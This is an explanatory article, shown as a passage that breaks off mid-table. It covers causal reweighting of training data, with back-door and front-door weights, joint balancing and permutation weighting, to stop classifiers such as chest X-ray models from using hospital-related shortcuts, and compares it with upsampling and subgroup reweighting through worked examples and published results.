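# Causal reweighting of training data to remove bias before training, compared with upsampling and subgroup reweighting

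## Confounded training data and correcting it before training

Causal reweighting prepares training data for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new inputs. It addresses a bias that can arise when something about how people collected the examples predicts the label but has no bearing on what the classifier should recognise. The analyst draws a diagram of the causes behind the data, uses it to derive a weight for every training example, resamples the data in proportion to the weights, and then trains the classifier as usual. Two simpler alternatives are upsampling, which repeats examples from small groups until the groups have the desired sizes, and subgroup reweighting, which makes errors on those groups count for more. The main question about causal reweighting is whether using the diagram improves on these alternatives, and the answer depends a good deal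 on what the analyst has recorded.

### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

In medical imaging, for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Zech and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the patients, since most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Their labelling software also raised Mount Sinai's figure by counting an image as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

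Their measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone, 0.733 on the NIH ones, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. The combined AUC is higher than the Mount Sinai and NIH AUCs because pooling creates many pairs in which the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

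Another network could recognise the hospital an image came from, identifying NIH images with 99.95% accuracy. Technicians place metal tokens in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, and these tokens differ by site. Cropping them out would not have helped much, because about 36 of the 49 regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

A network may be able to identify the hospital an image came from without using that information to score pneumonia. Zech and colleagues gave better evidence of such dependence by assembling cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When each hospital had 5% pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai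 had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap of 0.26 is well outside the error.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The hospital is a *confounder*, a variable that affects the input and either influences the label or shares a cause with it.

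Newer and larger networks have the same weakness. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) examined six pathology foundation models, which are large networks that have already learned general features from tissue images. The study trained slide classifiers on top of these models, varying the link between diagnosis and medical centre from none to complete, and always tested them on slides without the link. Accuracy fell in most configurations as the link grew stronger. The study also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes centre-specific shifts from the networks' features, but it lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 comparisons. It is evidently hard to remove hospital information from the features without losing something else. Causal reweighting leaves the hospital's marks in the images but stops them from predicting the diagnosis in the training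 data.

### A thousand X-rays

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 X-rays from two hospitals.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 640 | 160 | 800 | 80% |
| Hospital B | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

A classifier that identifies only the hospital, labelling every patient from A "ill" and every patient from B "healthy", correctly classifies 640 + 160 = 800 patients, or 80%. Labelling every patient "ill" would give 68%. The hospital-based classifier has an AUC of 0.72, although it uses no information about the lungs.

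A real network would combine the shortcut with genuine evidence. Suppose a certain shadow is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones at both hospitals. At A, the odds of illness are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the lungs, and the shadow raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. At B, the shadow raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%. The network would therefore label a patient with the shadow "ill" at A and "healthy" at B, whereas a reader who did not know the hospital would put the probability of illness at 86%. For data with these proportions, 92% and 43% are the correct answers. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) minimizes the average loss over the training data, so it tends to push the network toward them.

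The answers go wrong once the proportions change, which can happen even when the hospitals stay the same. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call such a change "provenance shift". In one of their examples, a site supplied a deliberately selected sample of clinical notes for training, many of which mentioned substance abuse. When the site returns to its normal flow of patients, the classifier overestimates how many of the site's notes mention the problem.

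Average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a confounder value, so the X-rays form four groups. The hospital detector is right about every ill patient at A and every healthy patient at B, and wrong about everybody else. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. The 40 ill patients at B make up only 4% of the data, so a classifier could miss all of them and still have a respectable average accuracy. Splitting results by a suspected shortcut reveals such failures. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a case from work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. The network's AUC was 0.940 on images that showed a drain but 0.770 on images that did not, which come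 from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Let X be the input (the image), Y the label and U the confounder (the hospital). Pneumonia changes the lungs (Y → X), the hospital's equipment leaves traces in the image (U → X), and its mix of patients shifts the label (U → Y). Papers letter these variables differently; Tan and colleagues write Z for the confounder. Label and image are therefore associated in two ways, through the direct arrow Y → X and through the path Y ← U → X. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) explains that a common cause produces an association between its effects, and that this association disappears when the cause is held fixed.

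Some graphs also contain a *mediator* Z, a variable through which the label affects the input (Y → Z → X). *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a biomarker of the disease. A mediator is useful when nobody recorded the confounder.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable. Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(y) for this, and Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) surveys the theory. In a standard example, which *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses, stained fingers help to predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but cleaning them does not change the risk.

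For the X-rays, P(x | y) is the distribution of images among patients who happen to have label y. The *interventional distribution* P(x | do(y)) is the distribution that would arise if an experimenter assigned the label, regardless of hospital. With a single confounder the two are

P(x | y) = Σᵤ P(x | y, u) P(u | y)

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ P(x | y, u) P(u)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. The first weights the hospitals by their proportions *within each class*, so A supplies 94% of the ill patients (640 of 680) but only 50% of the healthy ones (160 of 320). The second weights them by their overall proportions, so 80% of the images are from A whether the patients are ill or healthy. How an ill patient's X-ray looks at a given hospital, P(x | y, u), is the same in both. A classifier trained on a sample of the second kind gains nothing from recognising hospital A, since A is equally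 common in both classes.

Researchers can't randomly give people pneumonia, so the method uses existing data to compute what such an experiment would have produced. The interventional distribution is *identifiable* if the observed data and the causal graph are enough to compute it. If they are not, Gowda and colleagues point out, no technique can truly remove the bias.

### Before training or during it

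Some remedies for confounding change the data and leave the training program alone. The analyst may discard or repeat examples, match ill patients with similar healthy ones, or resample with causal weights. Other remedies change the training itself. A programmer may add a penalty when the network's internal features reveal the hospital, or search for a predictor that works equally well in data from several sources. Weighting the loss falls between the two, because the analyst can fix the weights in advance but the training program has to multiply each example's error by its weight.

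Resampling the data before training makes it possible to use any learning algorithm without modifying it, which was Little and Badawy's aim in *Causal bootstrapping* (2020). Extra records such as hospital codes or biomarkers are needed only to compute the weights, and the finished classifier takes only the X-ray as input. If the hospital code were instead an additional input to the network, every future user would have to supply it, and the network could use it directly as a shortcut.

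### Four test sets

A test set drawn in the same way as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Gowda and colleagues therefore use four kinds. The *confounded* set has the same link between label and confounder as the training data. In the *unconfounded* set the link is absent, and in the *reversed* set it runs the other way. The *unseen-source* set comes from a hospital that contributed nothing to training. For the first three, the performance of the pure hospital detector follows from the counts alone (the hospitals keep their sizes, and the unconfounded set keeps the overall 68% of ill patients):

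| Test set | A: ill / healthy | B: ill / healthy | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 640 / 160 | 40 / 160 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Unconfounded | 544 / 256 | 136 / 64 | 61% | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 160 / 640 | 160 / 40 | 20% | 0.28 |

The 61% in the middle row overstates the classifier's performance because it results from the large number of ill patients at the larger hospital. The AUC of 0.50 more accurately reflects a classifier with no information. A classifier that relied only on the lungs would have roughly the same AUC in all three rows. The reversed set is the hardest test of the three because the shortcut makes predictions worse there.

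A poor result at an unseen hospital is harder to interpret, because much else changes along with the hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained networks on NIH images only, so that the networks could not use differences in prevalence between hospitals as a clue. One of these networks kept most of its ranking ability at Stanford, where its average AUC was 0.824 against 0.857 at NIH for the same findings, and it did better in Hanoi than at NIH. But with the decision threshold tuned at NIH, the share of pulmonary edema cases it caught fell from 42% at NIH to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked edema patients well. A bad threshold calls for recalibration at the new hospital. Rebalancing the training data by hospital could not have fixed it, because all the data came from one hospital.

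### From causal bootstrapping to neural networks

Statisticians were weighting data against confounding before machine learning adopted the practice. To estimate the effect of a treatment, they weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient received. Landeiro and Culotta brought a related adjustment to classifiers in 2016, but it required an explicit probability model as the predictor. In 2018, Chyzhyk and colleagues drew less confounded subsamples from existing data, but their method did not guarantee that label and confounder would keep their original frequencies. Little and Badawy generalised the idea in causal bootstrapping, first posted in 2019. They derive weights for resampling data with replacement (the bootstrap) for a wide range of causal graphs in which P(x | do(y)) is identifiable. In one of their tests, the brightness of a handwritten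 digit indicated whether it was a 2 or a 6. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 96% on similar data but 58% when brightness carried no information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After causal bootstrapping, it scored 93% on the same unconfounded test. Gowda and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks in 2021, derived weights for three more causal graphs and compared it with upsampling. Later work such as *Mechanism Learning* (2024) builds on the version for unrecorded confounders.

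The 2021 paper's subtitle, *Causal Data Augmentation for Pre-training Debiasing*, contains two terms that mislead a present-day reader. "Pre-training" means "before training", not the pretraining of a large model on general data, which is the sense Zech and colleagues use for networks that first learned from everyday photographs. "Data augmentation" is the paper's name for upsampling, the simpler method against which Gowda and colleagues compare causal bootstrapping. Most researchers, including Castro and colleagues, use the term for making new training images by randomly changing old ones, such as by adding noise or a slight distortion, whereas upsampling creates no new images.

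## Weights when the confounder is recorded

When a hospital code accompanies every X-ray, the weights follow from the formula for the interventional distribution:

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ P(x | y, u) P(u)

Statisticians call this the back-door adjustment formula because it adjusts for paths such as Y ← U → X, which start with an arrow pointing into the label Y. The formula includes P(x | y, u), the probability of one particular X-ray among, say, the ill patients at hospital A. Nobody can write down that probability for an image with thousands of pixels. Little and Badawy avoid having to do so by rearranging the formula so that it uses the images only as examples to copy.

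### From the formula to a weight

By the definition of conditional probability, P(x | y, u) equals P(x, y, u) / P(y, u). Substituting this leaves the factor P(u) / P(y, u), which is just 1 / P(y | u), so

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ P(x, y, u) / P(y | u)

The training data provide a crude but serviceable estimate of P(x, y, u). This is the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each of the N recorded triples (xₙ, yₙ, uₙ) and none anywhere else. With this estimate in the formula, each example contributes to the sum over u only at its own hospital. Write 1[yₙ = y] for a quantity that is 1 when example n has label y and 0 otherwise. The result is

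P(x | do(y)) ≈ Σₙ 1[x = xₙ] wₙ(y), with wₙ(y) = 1[yₙ = y] / (N P(y | uₙ))

These are the *back-door weights*. To imitate P(x | do(ill)), the analyst weights each ill patient in the data by the inverse of the illness rate at that patient's hospital. An ill patient from a hospital where illness is rare therefore counts for more. The weights don't depend on the pixels, so the analyst only has to estimate P(y | u), which for two hospitals and two labels means counting the patients in four groups.

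In the example of 1,000 X-rays, 80% of hospital A's patients and 20% of hospital B's are ill. Leaving out the common factor 1/N, an ill patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 at A and 1 / 0.2 = 5 at B, while a healthy patient gets 5 at A and 1.25 at B. The 640 ill patients from A then have a total weight of 800, and the 40 from B have a total of 200. The totals for healthy patients are also 800 and 200, so A has 80% of the weight in both classes, which is its share of all patients. Each class's weights sum to N, or to 1 with the factor 1/N included, as long as every hospital has both ill and healthy patients, because a group with no patients cannot be reweighted.

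### Drawing the new training set

Little and Badawy's algorithm goes through the original examples one at a time. For the nth example, it takes the label yₙ, computes every example's weight for that label, draws one example i with probability proportional to its weight, and adds the pair (xᵢ, yₙ) to the new data set. Examples with any other label have zero weight, so the drawn example's original label is always yₙ. When there are only a few classes, it takes less work to draw all the examples for each class at once. Gowda and colleagues do this, drawing N × P(y) examples (rounded down) with replacement for each class y.

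For the X-rays that means 680 draws among the ill and 320 among the healthy:

| Group | Original examples | Weight (× N) | Expected in the resample | Average copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 640 | 1.25 | 544 | 0.85 |
| Ill, hospital B | 40 | 5 | 136 | 3.4 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 160 | 5 | 256 | 1.6 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 160 | 1.25 | 64 | 0.4 |

The odds of illness are now 2.125 to 1 at both A (544 to 256) and B (136 to 64). In the original data, a patient with a lung shadow had a 92% probability of illness at A and 43% at B. That probability is now 86% at both.

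The counts in the table are averages, and in any one resample the number of ill patients from B will usually be within about ten of 136. Each resample contains some images several times and omits others, including those of about two thirds of the healthy patients from B. Little and Badawy warn that the copies can spoil an evaluation. If the analyst splits the resample at random into training and test sets, the same X-ray can end up in both, and a network that has memorised it will appear to perform better than it does. The split should keep all copies of an image in the same set.

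Keeping the original class sizes is optional. Drawing 500 ill and 500 healthy patients would give 400 from A and 100 from B in each class, so the hospital still would not help predict the diagnosis. However, the classifier would learn to attach a different probability to the same evidence. With equal classes, the same shadow implies 75% instead of 86%. *Mechanism Learning* notes that matching the observed label frequencies avoids this kind of shift, while a uniform distribution may suit data with very unequal classes. For very large data sets, Little and Badawy suggest a smaller resample spread evenly over the labels.

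### Joint balancing and inverse probability weighting

The resample still has 800 images from A and 200 from B, and still 680 ill patients and 320 healthy ones. Only the pairing of hospital and diagnosis has changed. An analyst could have started from that requirement and never mentioned interventions. *Joint balancing* gives each example the weight

P(y) P(u) / P(y, u)

The numerator of an example's weight is the frequency its group would have if label and confounder were independent, and the denominator is the group's actual frequency. For the ill patients at B, the weight is 0.68 × 0.20 / 0.04 = 3.4, which is the number of copies in the table. The two match exactly for every group because P(u) / P(y, u) equals 1 / P(y | u). The joint balancing weight is the back-door weight multiplied by the frequency of the class.

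That extra factor is the same for everybody in a class, so it makes no difference when the analyst fixes the class sizes by resampling. But it matters if the analyst instead multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Without it, the back-door weights add up to 1,000 for the ill and 1,000 for the healthy, so training would proceed as though the two were equally common.

Researchers have also derived the same weights in other ways. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight the loss by P(y)P(u) / P(y, u). Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the equivalent P(y) / P(y | u). Both consider a family of possible data sets that differ only in how the label and confounder are associated, and both aim for the one in which the two are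 independent. Neither derivation requires the hospital to influence the diagnosis. In Makar and colleagues' graph, the two are associated through an unrecorded third variable, such as the setting in which the data were collected. The weights are the same because they depend only on the table of label and confounder counts, so they can't show whether the graph is right.

Makar and colleagues also prove that if the label affects only part of the input, and that part can be recovered exactly from the whole, then the best predictor for the balanced distribution uses that part alone. Its expected loss stays the same however strongly the label and confounder are associated in the test data. Weighting alone would find this predictor with enough data, but the weighted estimates vary a lot when data is limited, so Makar and colleagues add a penalty during training.

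The assumption that the relevant part is recoverable is a real restriction, because some inputs mix label and confounder. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, all the variables are numbers, and the input consists of two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the confounder and one of the label plus the confounder. Adding the two cancels the confounder. But the second measurement is less noisy, so even on perfectly balanced data the best prediction relies on it more and keeps some of the confounder. If label and confounder move in opposite directions in the test data, the prediction gets worse, sometimes worse than one that ignores the input. Puli and colleagues therefore add a step after the weighting, in which they search for features of the input that, once known, leave the confounder with no further information about the label. Balancing alone removes the reward for recognising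 the hospital as such, but the hospital may still influence some of the useful features.

The link to inverse probability weighting appears in averages. Take some numerical feature of the images, such as brightness, and average it with the back-door weights for label y:

E[X | do(y)] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ xₙ 1[yₙ = y] / P(y | uₙ)

As Little and Badawy point out, this is the classical inverse probability weighting estimator, with the label as the treatment and the image as the outcome. If hospital A's images have an average brightness of 60 and hospital B's 40, and illness has no effect on brightness, the unweighted averages are 58.8 for the ill and 50 for the healthy, a difference that comes entirely from the hospitals. The weighted average is 56 for both groups.

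Joint balancing also has a counterpart in research on treatment effects. Inverse probability weights can vary greatly when some treatments are rare, and in 1997 Robins proposed "stabilized" weights, which put the overall frequency of the treatment in the numerator. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) shows that the stabilized weight equals the product of the two separate frequencies divided by the joint frequency, or P(y)P(u) / P(y, u) in the notation used here.

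### Graphs with more variables

Hospital is rarely the only thing on record. Little and Badawy give a general formula for graphs in which every variable is recorded and everything apart from the label and the image is a direct cause of the image. Call those other causes E, and write pa(v) for the direct causes, or parents, of a variable v. When the label is also a direct cause of the image, the weight is

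wₙ(y) = (1/N) × 1[yₙ = y] × Πᵥ P(v | pa(v)) / P(y, E)

where the product runs over the variables in E and each of them takes the value recorded for example n. With the hospital as the only member of E, this is P(uₙ) / P(y, uₙ), the back-door weight again.

Now suppose that the scanner model S also affects the image and that each hospital buys its own scanners. The numerator becomes P(u)P(s | u) and the denominator becomes P(u)P(y | u)P(s | u), so P(s | u) cancels. In any graph of this kind, the denominator P(y, E) is P(y | pa(y)) times the numerator, so the ratio is always 1 / P(y | pa(y)). The analyst therefore needs only the direct causes of the label, however many things affect the image. This fits Little and Badawy's remark that those direct causes always suffice for back-door adjustment. When the label affects the image only through a mediator, the indicator 1[yₙ = y] disappears from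 the formula.

The Python package *CausalBootstrapping*, available on PyPI, can do this algebra. It takes a causal graph written as a list of arrows and returns the formula for the interventional distribution, the weight function and a list of the distributions that the user has to estimate. The package's demonstration uses a graph with a recorded confounder, a mediator and some unrecorded confounding. It estimates the distributions with histograms and then resamples the data. A linear classifier correctly labels 65% of 2,000 unconfounded test points when trained on the original data and 72% when trained on the resampled data.

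Gowda and colleagues add a variable of a different sort in a graph they call "biased care". The level of care D that a patient receives depends on both the disease and the confounder, as when a health system relies on race in deciding whom to treat first. They derive

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ Σ_d P(x | u, y) P(d | u, y) P(u)

The care level appears in one factor only, and for any given hospital and diagnosis the probabilities of the different care levels add up to 1. Summing over d therefore removes it and leaves the ordinary adjustment formula. The same thing happens in the weight that they derive from this expression:

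wₙ(y) = (1/N) × 1[yₙ = y] × Σ_d P(d | uₙ, y) / P(y | uₙ) = 1[yₙ = y] / (N P(y | uₙ))

So the plain back-door weight is the right one for the biased-care graph, and the analyst gains nothing by recording the care level. Inserting each patient's own care level in place of the sum could do harm. In Gowda and colleagues' simulations, 95% of the ill patients at one of the hospitals get the higher level of care. Those patients would then get 19 times the weight of the ill patients at the same hospital who don't get that care, for no causal reason.

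The experimental results agree with the algebra. Gowda and colleagues trained networks to detect atelectasis (partial lung collapse) on X-rays from a Boston hospital and Stanford, with a 95% link between hospital and diagnosis. After causal bootstrapping for the simple graph, the AUC was 0.730 on unconfounded test images and 0.728 on images with the link reversed. For the biased-care graph, the AUCs were 0.736 and 0.742. The differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

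### Continuous labels and confounders

When the labels and confounders are discrete, we can estimate P(y | u) by counting, and the method has no settings to tune. Little and Badawy note that the only error it adds to those already in the data is the randomness of the resampling. Counting fails when the confounder is a patient's age in days or a vector of measurements, because hardly any two patients share a value.

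Little and Badawy suggest a kernel density estimate, which approximates the distribution by placing a small smooth bump, the kernel, on every data point and adding the bumps up. The derivation and the form of the weight stay the same, with the smoothed estimate of P(y | u) in the denominator. The analyst now has to choose the width of the bumps, and the estimates become unreliable when the confounder has many dimensions and the data are few. The method does not require kernels, and Little and Badawy acknowledge that an explicit probability model may be more dependable.

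A continuous label needs one more change. If the task is to predict lung capacity in litres, no other patient will have exactly the value 3.21, and the indicator 1[yₙ = y] would select a single image. A kernel takes its place, so that patients with nearby values also have a chance of selection:

wᵢ = K[yᵢ − yₙ] / (N P(yₙ | uᵢ))

The algorithm simulates each observed label once, which reproduces the distribution of labels exactly. It may pair the label 3.21 with the image of a patient whose capacity was 3.15. Allowing such small errors gives the algorithm enough images to choose from, but a wider kernel makes the errors larger.

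The analyst can also use a kernel for the image, drawing a slightly altered version of the selected image instead of copying it. Statisticians call this a smoothed bootstrap, and it makes every example in the resample unique. Little and Badawy caution that for inputs with as many dimensions as an X-ray, the altered versions may be very different from anything a real scanner produces, unless the original sample is large.

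A trained model can also estimate P(y | u), which helps when the confounder is an image and a table of counts won't work. Puli and colleagues do this with chest X-rays for which no hospital code is available. They treat the parts of the image outside the lungs as the confounder and train a model to predict pneumonia from those parts alone. The model's predictions are used as the denominator of the weight, so images count for more when the areas outside the lungs suggest the wrong diagnosis, as with the ill patients from hospital B.

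Estimating P(y | u) and then dividing by it has a weakness, which is that a slightly wrong model can leave label and confounder associated after the weighting. *Permutation weighting*, the method of Arbour and colleagues, estimates the whole ratio P(y)P(u) / P(y, u) in one step. The analyst takes the list of real pairs (y, u) and makes a second list by shuffling the labels among the examples. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every label and every confounder value but breaks the link between them. The analyst then trains an ordinary classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η(y, u) is the probability that it assigns to "shuffled", the weight is

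w(y, u) = η(y, u) / (1 − η(y, u))

In the X-ray example, the real list contains 40 pairs of "ill" with "hospital B", and a shuffled list contains 136 on average. A good classifier should therefore give such a pair a probability of 136 / 176, or 77%, of coming from the shuffled list. The odds are 136 / 40 = 3.4, which is the joint-balancing weight. If the label and confounder were already independent, the two lists would look alike, η would be one half everywhere, and every weight would be 1.

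The same procedure works for labels and confounders of any type, without assuming, for example, that the label follows a bell curve for each value of the confounder. Arbour and colleagues prove that the bounds on the remaining imbalance and on the bias of the estimated effect tighten as the classifier's error approaches the smallest achievable. The analyst can therefore use cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a classifier on held-out pairs, to help choose between classifiers. A single shuffle leaves some association by chance, so Arbour and colleagues average the weights over many shuffles, 100 in their experiments. A linear classifier also needs an input that combines y and u, such as their product, because the two lists contain the same values of y and of u and differ only in how those values are paired.

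The tests of permutation weighting concern treatment effects, not image classifiers. In a standard simulation with four background variables, ordinary inverse probability weights did well when the analyst had the right variables in the right form. The result changed when the analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables, which is closer to practice. With 2,000 examples, permutation weighting based on boosted decision trees then had about 30% less error than an established balancing method. It also reduced bias and variance in a simulation with a continuous treatment, based on survey data from 2,915 people.

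*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) applies permutation weighting to shortcuts in image recognition, following earlier work by Zheng and Makar. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on concepts a person can understand, then predicts the label from those scores. An expert reviews the concepts and rejects irrelevant ones, such as "beach" in a model that identifies birds. The model's scores on the rejected concepts, a list of continuous numbers for each image, serve as the confounder, and permutation weighting makes them independent of the label. The weights balance these scores rather than the actual backgrounds, so their effectiveness is limited by how accurately the scores capture those backgrounds. Enouen and Galhotra also found that training could become unstable when a few images had very large weights, so they added altered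 images to counter this. The complete procedure raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model, but that figure does not isolate the contribution of the weights.

### Little and Badawy's experiments

Little and Badawy tested back-door bootstrapping on simulated points, handwritten digits with altered brightness, and voice recordings. In each case they trained one classifier on the confounded data and another on the resampled data, then measured the accuracy of both on new data with and without the confounding. The figures are percentages, with the variation over ten runs.

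| Data | Training set | Confounded test | Unconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | Original | 97 ± 1 | 73 ± 3 |
| | Resampled | 95 ± 2 | 91 ± 1 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Original | 96 ± 1 | 58 ± 5 |
| | Resampled | 97 ± 2 | 93 ± 2 |
| Parkinson's voices | Original | 90 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 |
| | Resampled | 73 ± 7 | 69 ± 3 |

Each simulated point had two coordinates. The label shifted the first by 3 standard deviations and the confounder shifted the second by 4.8, so the shortcut was easier to detect than the real signal. The label and confounder agreed for 95% of the training points. Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier, separates the classes with a straight line. That line largely followed the confounder when fitted to the original data, but almost coincided with the correct boundary when fitted to the resampled data.

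The resampled classifier still scored four points lower on the unconfounded test than on the confounded one. The class sizes explain this gap better than any remaining reliance on the shortcut. In Little and Badawy's setup, one class has 81.5% of the training points but only half of the unconfounded test points, and their algorithm keeps the training proportions. A classifier that ignored the second coordinate but used 81.5% as the prior probability of the larger class would score 95% on the confounded test and 91% on the unconfounded one, the same as the reported figures. With equal classes in the resample, it would have scored 93% on the unconfounded test.

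For the digits, Little and Badawy brightened some of the 2,000 images by adding 100 to every pixel value (the maximum is 255). Brightness matched the digit 95% of the time. Resampling did not lower accuracy on the confounded test. Both classes were equally common throughout, so class sizes can't explain the remaining gap between 97% and 93%. The random forest may still have relied somewhat on brightness, but results varied enough between runs that the gap could be mostly noise.

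The voice recordings are the hardest case and the only one with real differences between sources. The classifier uses nine features of a sustained vowel to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The 1,191 recordings came from laboratories in the United States, Turkey and Spain, which used different equipment and recorded speakers of different languages. Little and Badawy exaggerated the confounding by resampling, so that 90% of the healthy recordings came from one laboratory and 90% of the Parkinson's recordings from another. A classifier that identified only the laboratory would then be right 92.5% of the time. The random forest trained on these data scored 90%, but only 57% on unconfounded recordings.

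Back-door bootstrapping raised that to 69%, a much smaller gain than for the digits. It also lowered accuracy on the confounded test by 17 points, because the forest could no longer rely on the laboratory.

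## Weights when the confounder is not recorded but a mediator is

Back-door weights require the confounder's value for every image. Often nobody has recorded it, and Gowda and colleagues point out that collecting it can burden the institution and compromise patients' confidentiality. The labels and images alone do not determine P(x | do(y)). Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, illustrate the problem with pictures of digits in which a hidden cause influences both the digit and the background colour. Causal models that fit the pictures equally well can imply different frequencies for each colour if an experimenter chose the digit. Chen and colleagues train image generators that represent a range of possible answers. (Their "causal bootstrap" is largely unrelated to Little and Badawy's method of the same name.) An analyst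 who wants a single training set for a classifier needs more information, which a recorded mediator can provide.

### The front-door criterion

The standard example is smoking. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture, the tobacco industry once argued against regulation by suggesting that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. If nobody has recorded the gene, comparing smokers with non-smokers can't rule this out. The economist Bellemare describes Pearl's usual illustration of a way around the problem, which uses the tar in people's lungs as a mediator.

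If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, the analyst can study the two steps separately. Comparing the tar of smokers and non-smokers shows how much tar smoking deposits, because nothing confounds that step. Tar and cancer have a misleading association, since people with the gene smoke more and so have more tar. But that association runs through smoking, which is recorded, so the analyst can remove it by comparing people with the same smoking habits but different amounts of tar. The analyst can then combine the two results to get the effect of smoking on cancer without knowing who has the gene.

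For a label Y, a mediator Z and an input X, the *front-door criterion* has three conditions:

- Every causal path from Y to X goes through Z.
- Y and Z have no unblocked back-door path between them, such as a common cause.
- Y blocks every back-door path from Z to X.

In the X-ray example, Z might be a biomarker of the disease. The hospital U may influence the diagnosis and the image, but it may influence the biomarker only through the diagnosis. The diagnosis may influence the image only through the biomarker. If these conditions hold, the number of unrecorded confounders doesn't matter. Little and Badawy regard this as a major advantage, because large parts of the causal graph can remain unknown.

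The two steps of the smoking argument correspond to these formulas:

P(z | do(y)) = P(z | y)

P(x | do(z)) = Σ_y′ P(x | y′, z) P(y′)

The second is a back-door adjustment with the label as the recorded confounder, and y′ runs over all the labels in the data. Since the label affects the image only through the mediator, the analyst can chain the two:

P(x | do(y)) = Σ_z P(z | y) Σ_y′ P(x | y′, z) P(y′)

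This is the front-door adjustment formula. It distinguishes the label y that the analyst wants to simulate from the labels y′ that the examples actually have.

### Deriving the front-door weight

The derivation again begins by removing the probability of an individual image. By the definition of conditional probability, P(x | y′, z) P(y′) equals P(x, y′, z) P(y′) / P(y′, z), which simplifies to P(x, y′, z) / P(z | y′). Therefore

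P(x | do(y)) = Σ_z Σ_y′ P(x, y′, z) P(z | y) / P(z | y′)

The empirical distribution replaces P(x, y′, z), so each example contributes only at its own mediator value zₙ and its own label yₙ. The *front-door weight* is

wₙ(y) = P(zₙ | y) / (N P(zₙ | yₙ))

If the diagnosis and the biomarker are both yes-or-no, the analyst can calculate every weight from a table of four counts. The weights do not depend on the pixels or the hospital.

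The front-door weight also lacks the factor 1[yₙ = y], which sets the back-door weight to zero for examples from other classes. An X-ray of a healthy patient can therefore have a positive weight when the analyst is simulating ill patients. If the algorithm draws that X-ray, it adds the image to the new data set with the label "ill". Gowda and colleagues make this relabelling an explicit step in their algorithm. Upsampling and subgroup reweighting never change an example's label.

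The causal graph justifies labelling a healthy patient as ill if the disease affects the image only through the biomarker. Among patients from the same hospital with the same biomarker value, X-rays of the ill and the healthy then have the same distribution, so the X-ray of a healthy patient with a positive biomarker can stand in for that of an ill one. If the disease also leaves other traces in the image, the relabelled X-rays lack those traces, and the network learns from wrong labels.

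### A worked example

Take 1,000 patients, 500 ill and 500 healthy. The biomarker is positive in 95% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Hospital A supplied 95% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, but nobody recorded the hospital. Among patients with the same diagnosis, biomarker and hospital are independent. To simulate the label "ill", the weights are:

| Original label | Biomarker | Patients | Weight (× N) | Total weight | Part from hospital A |
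|---|---|---|---|---|---|
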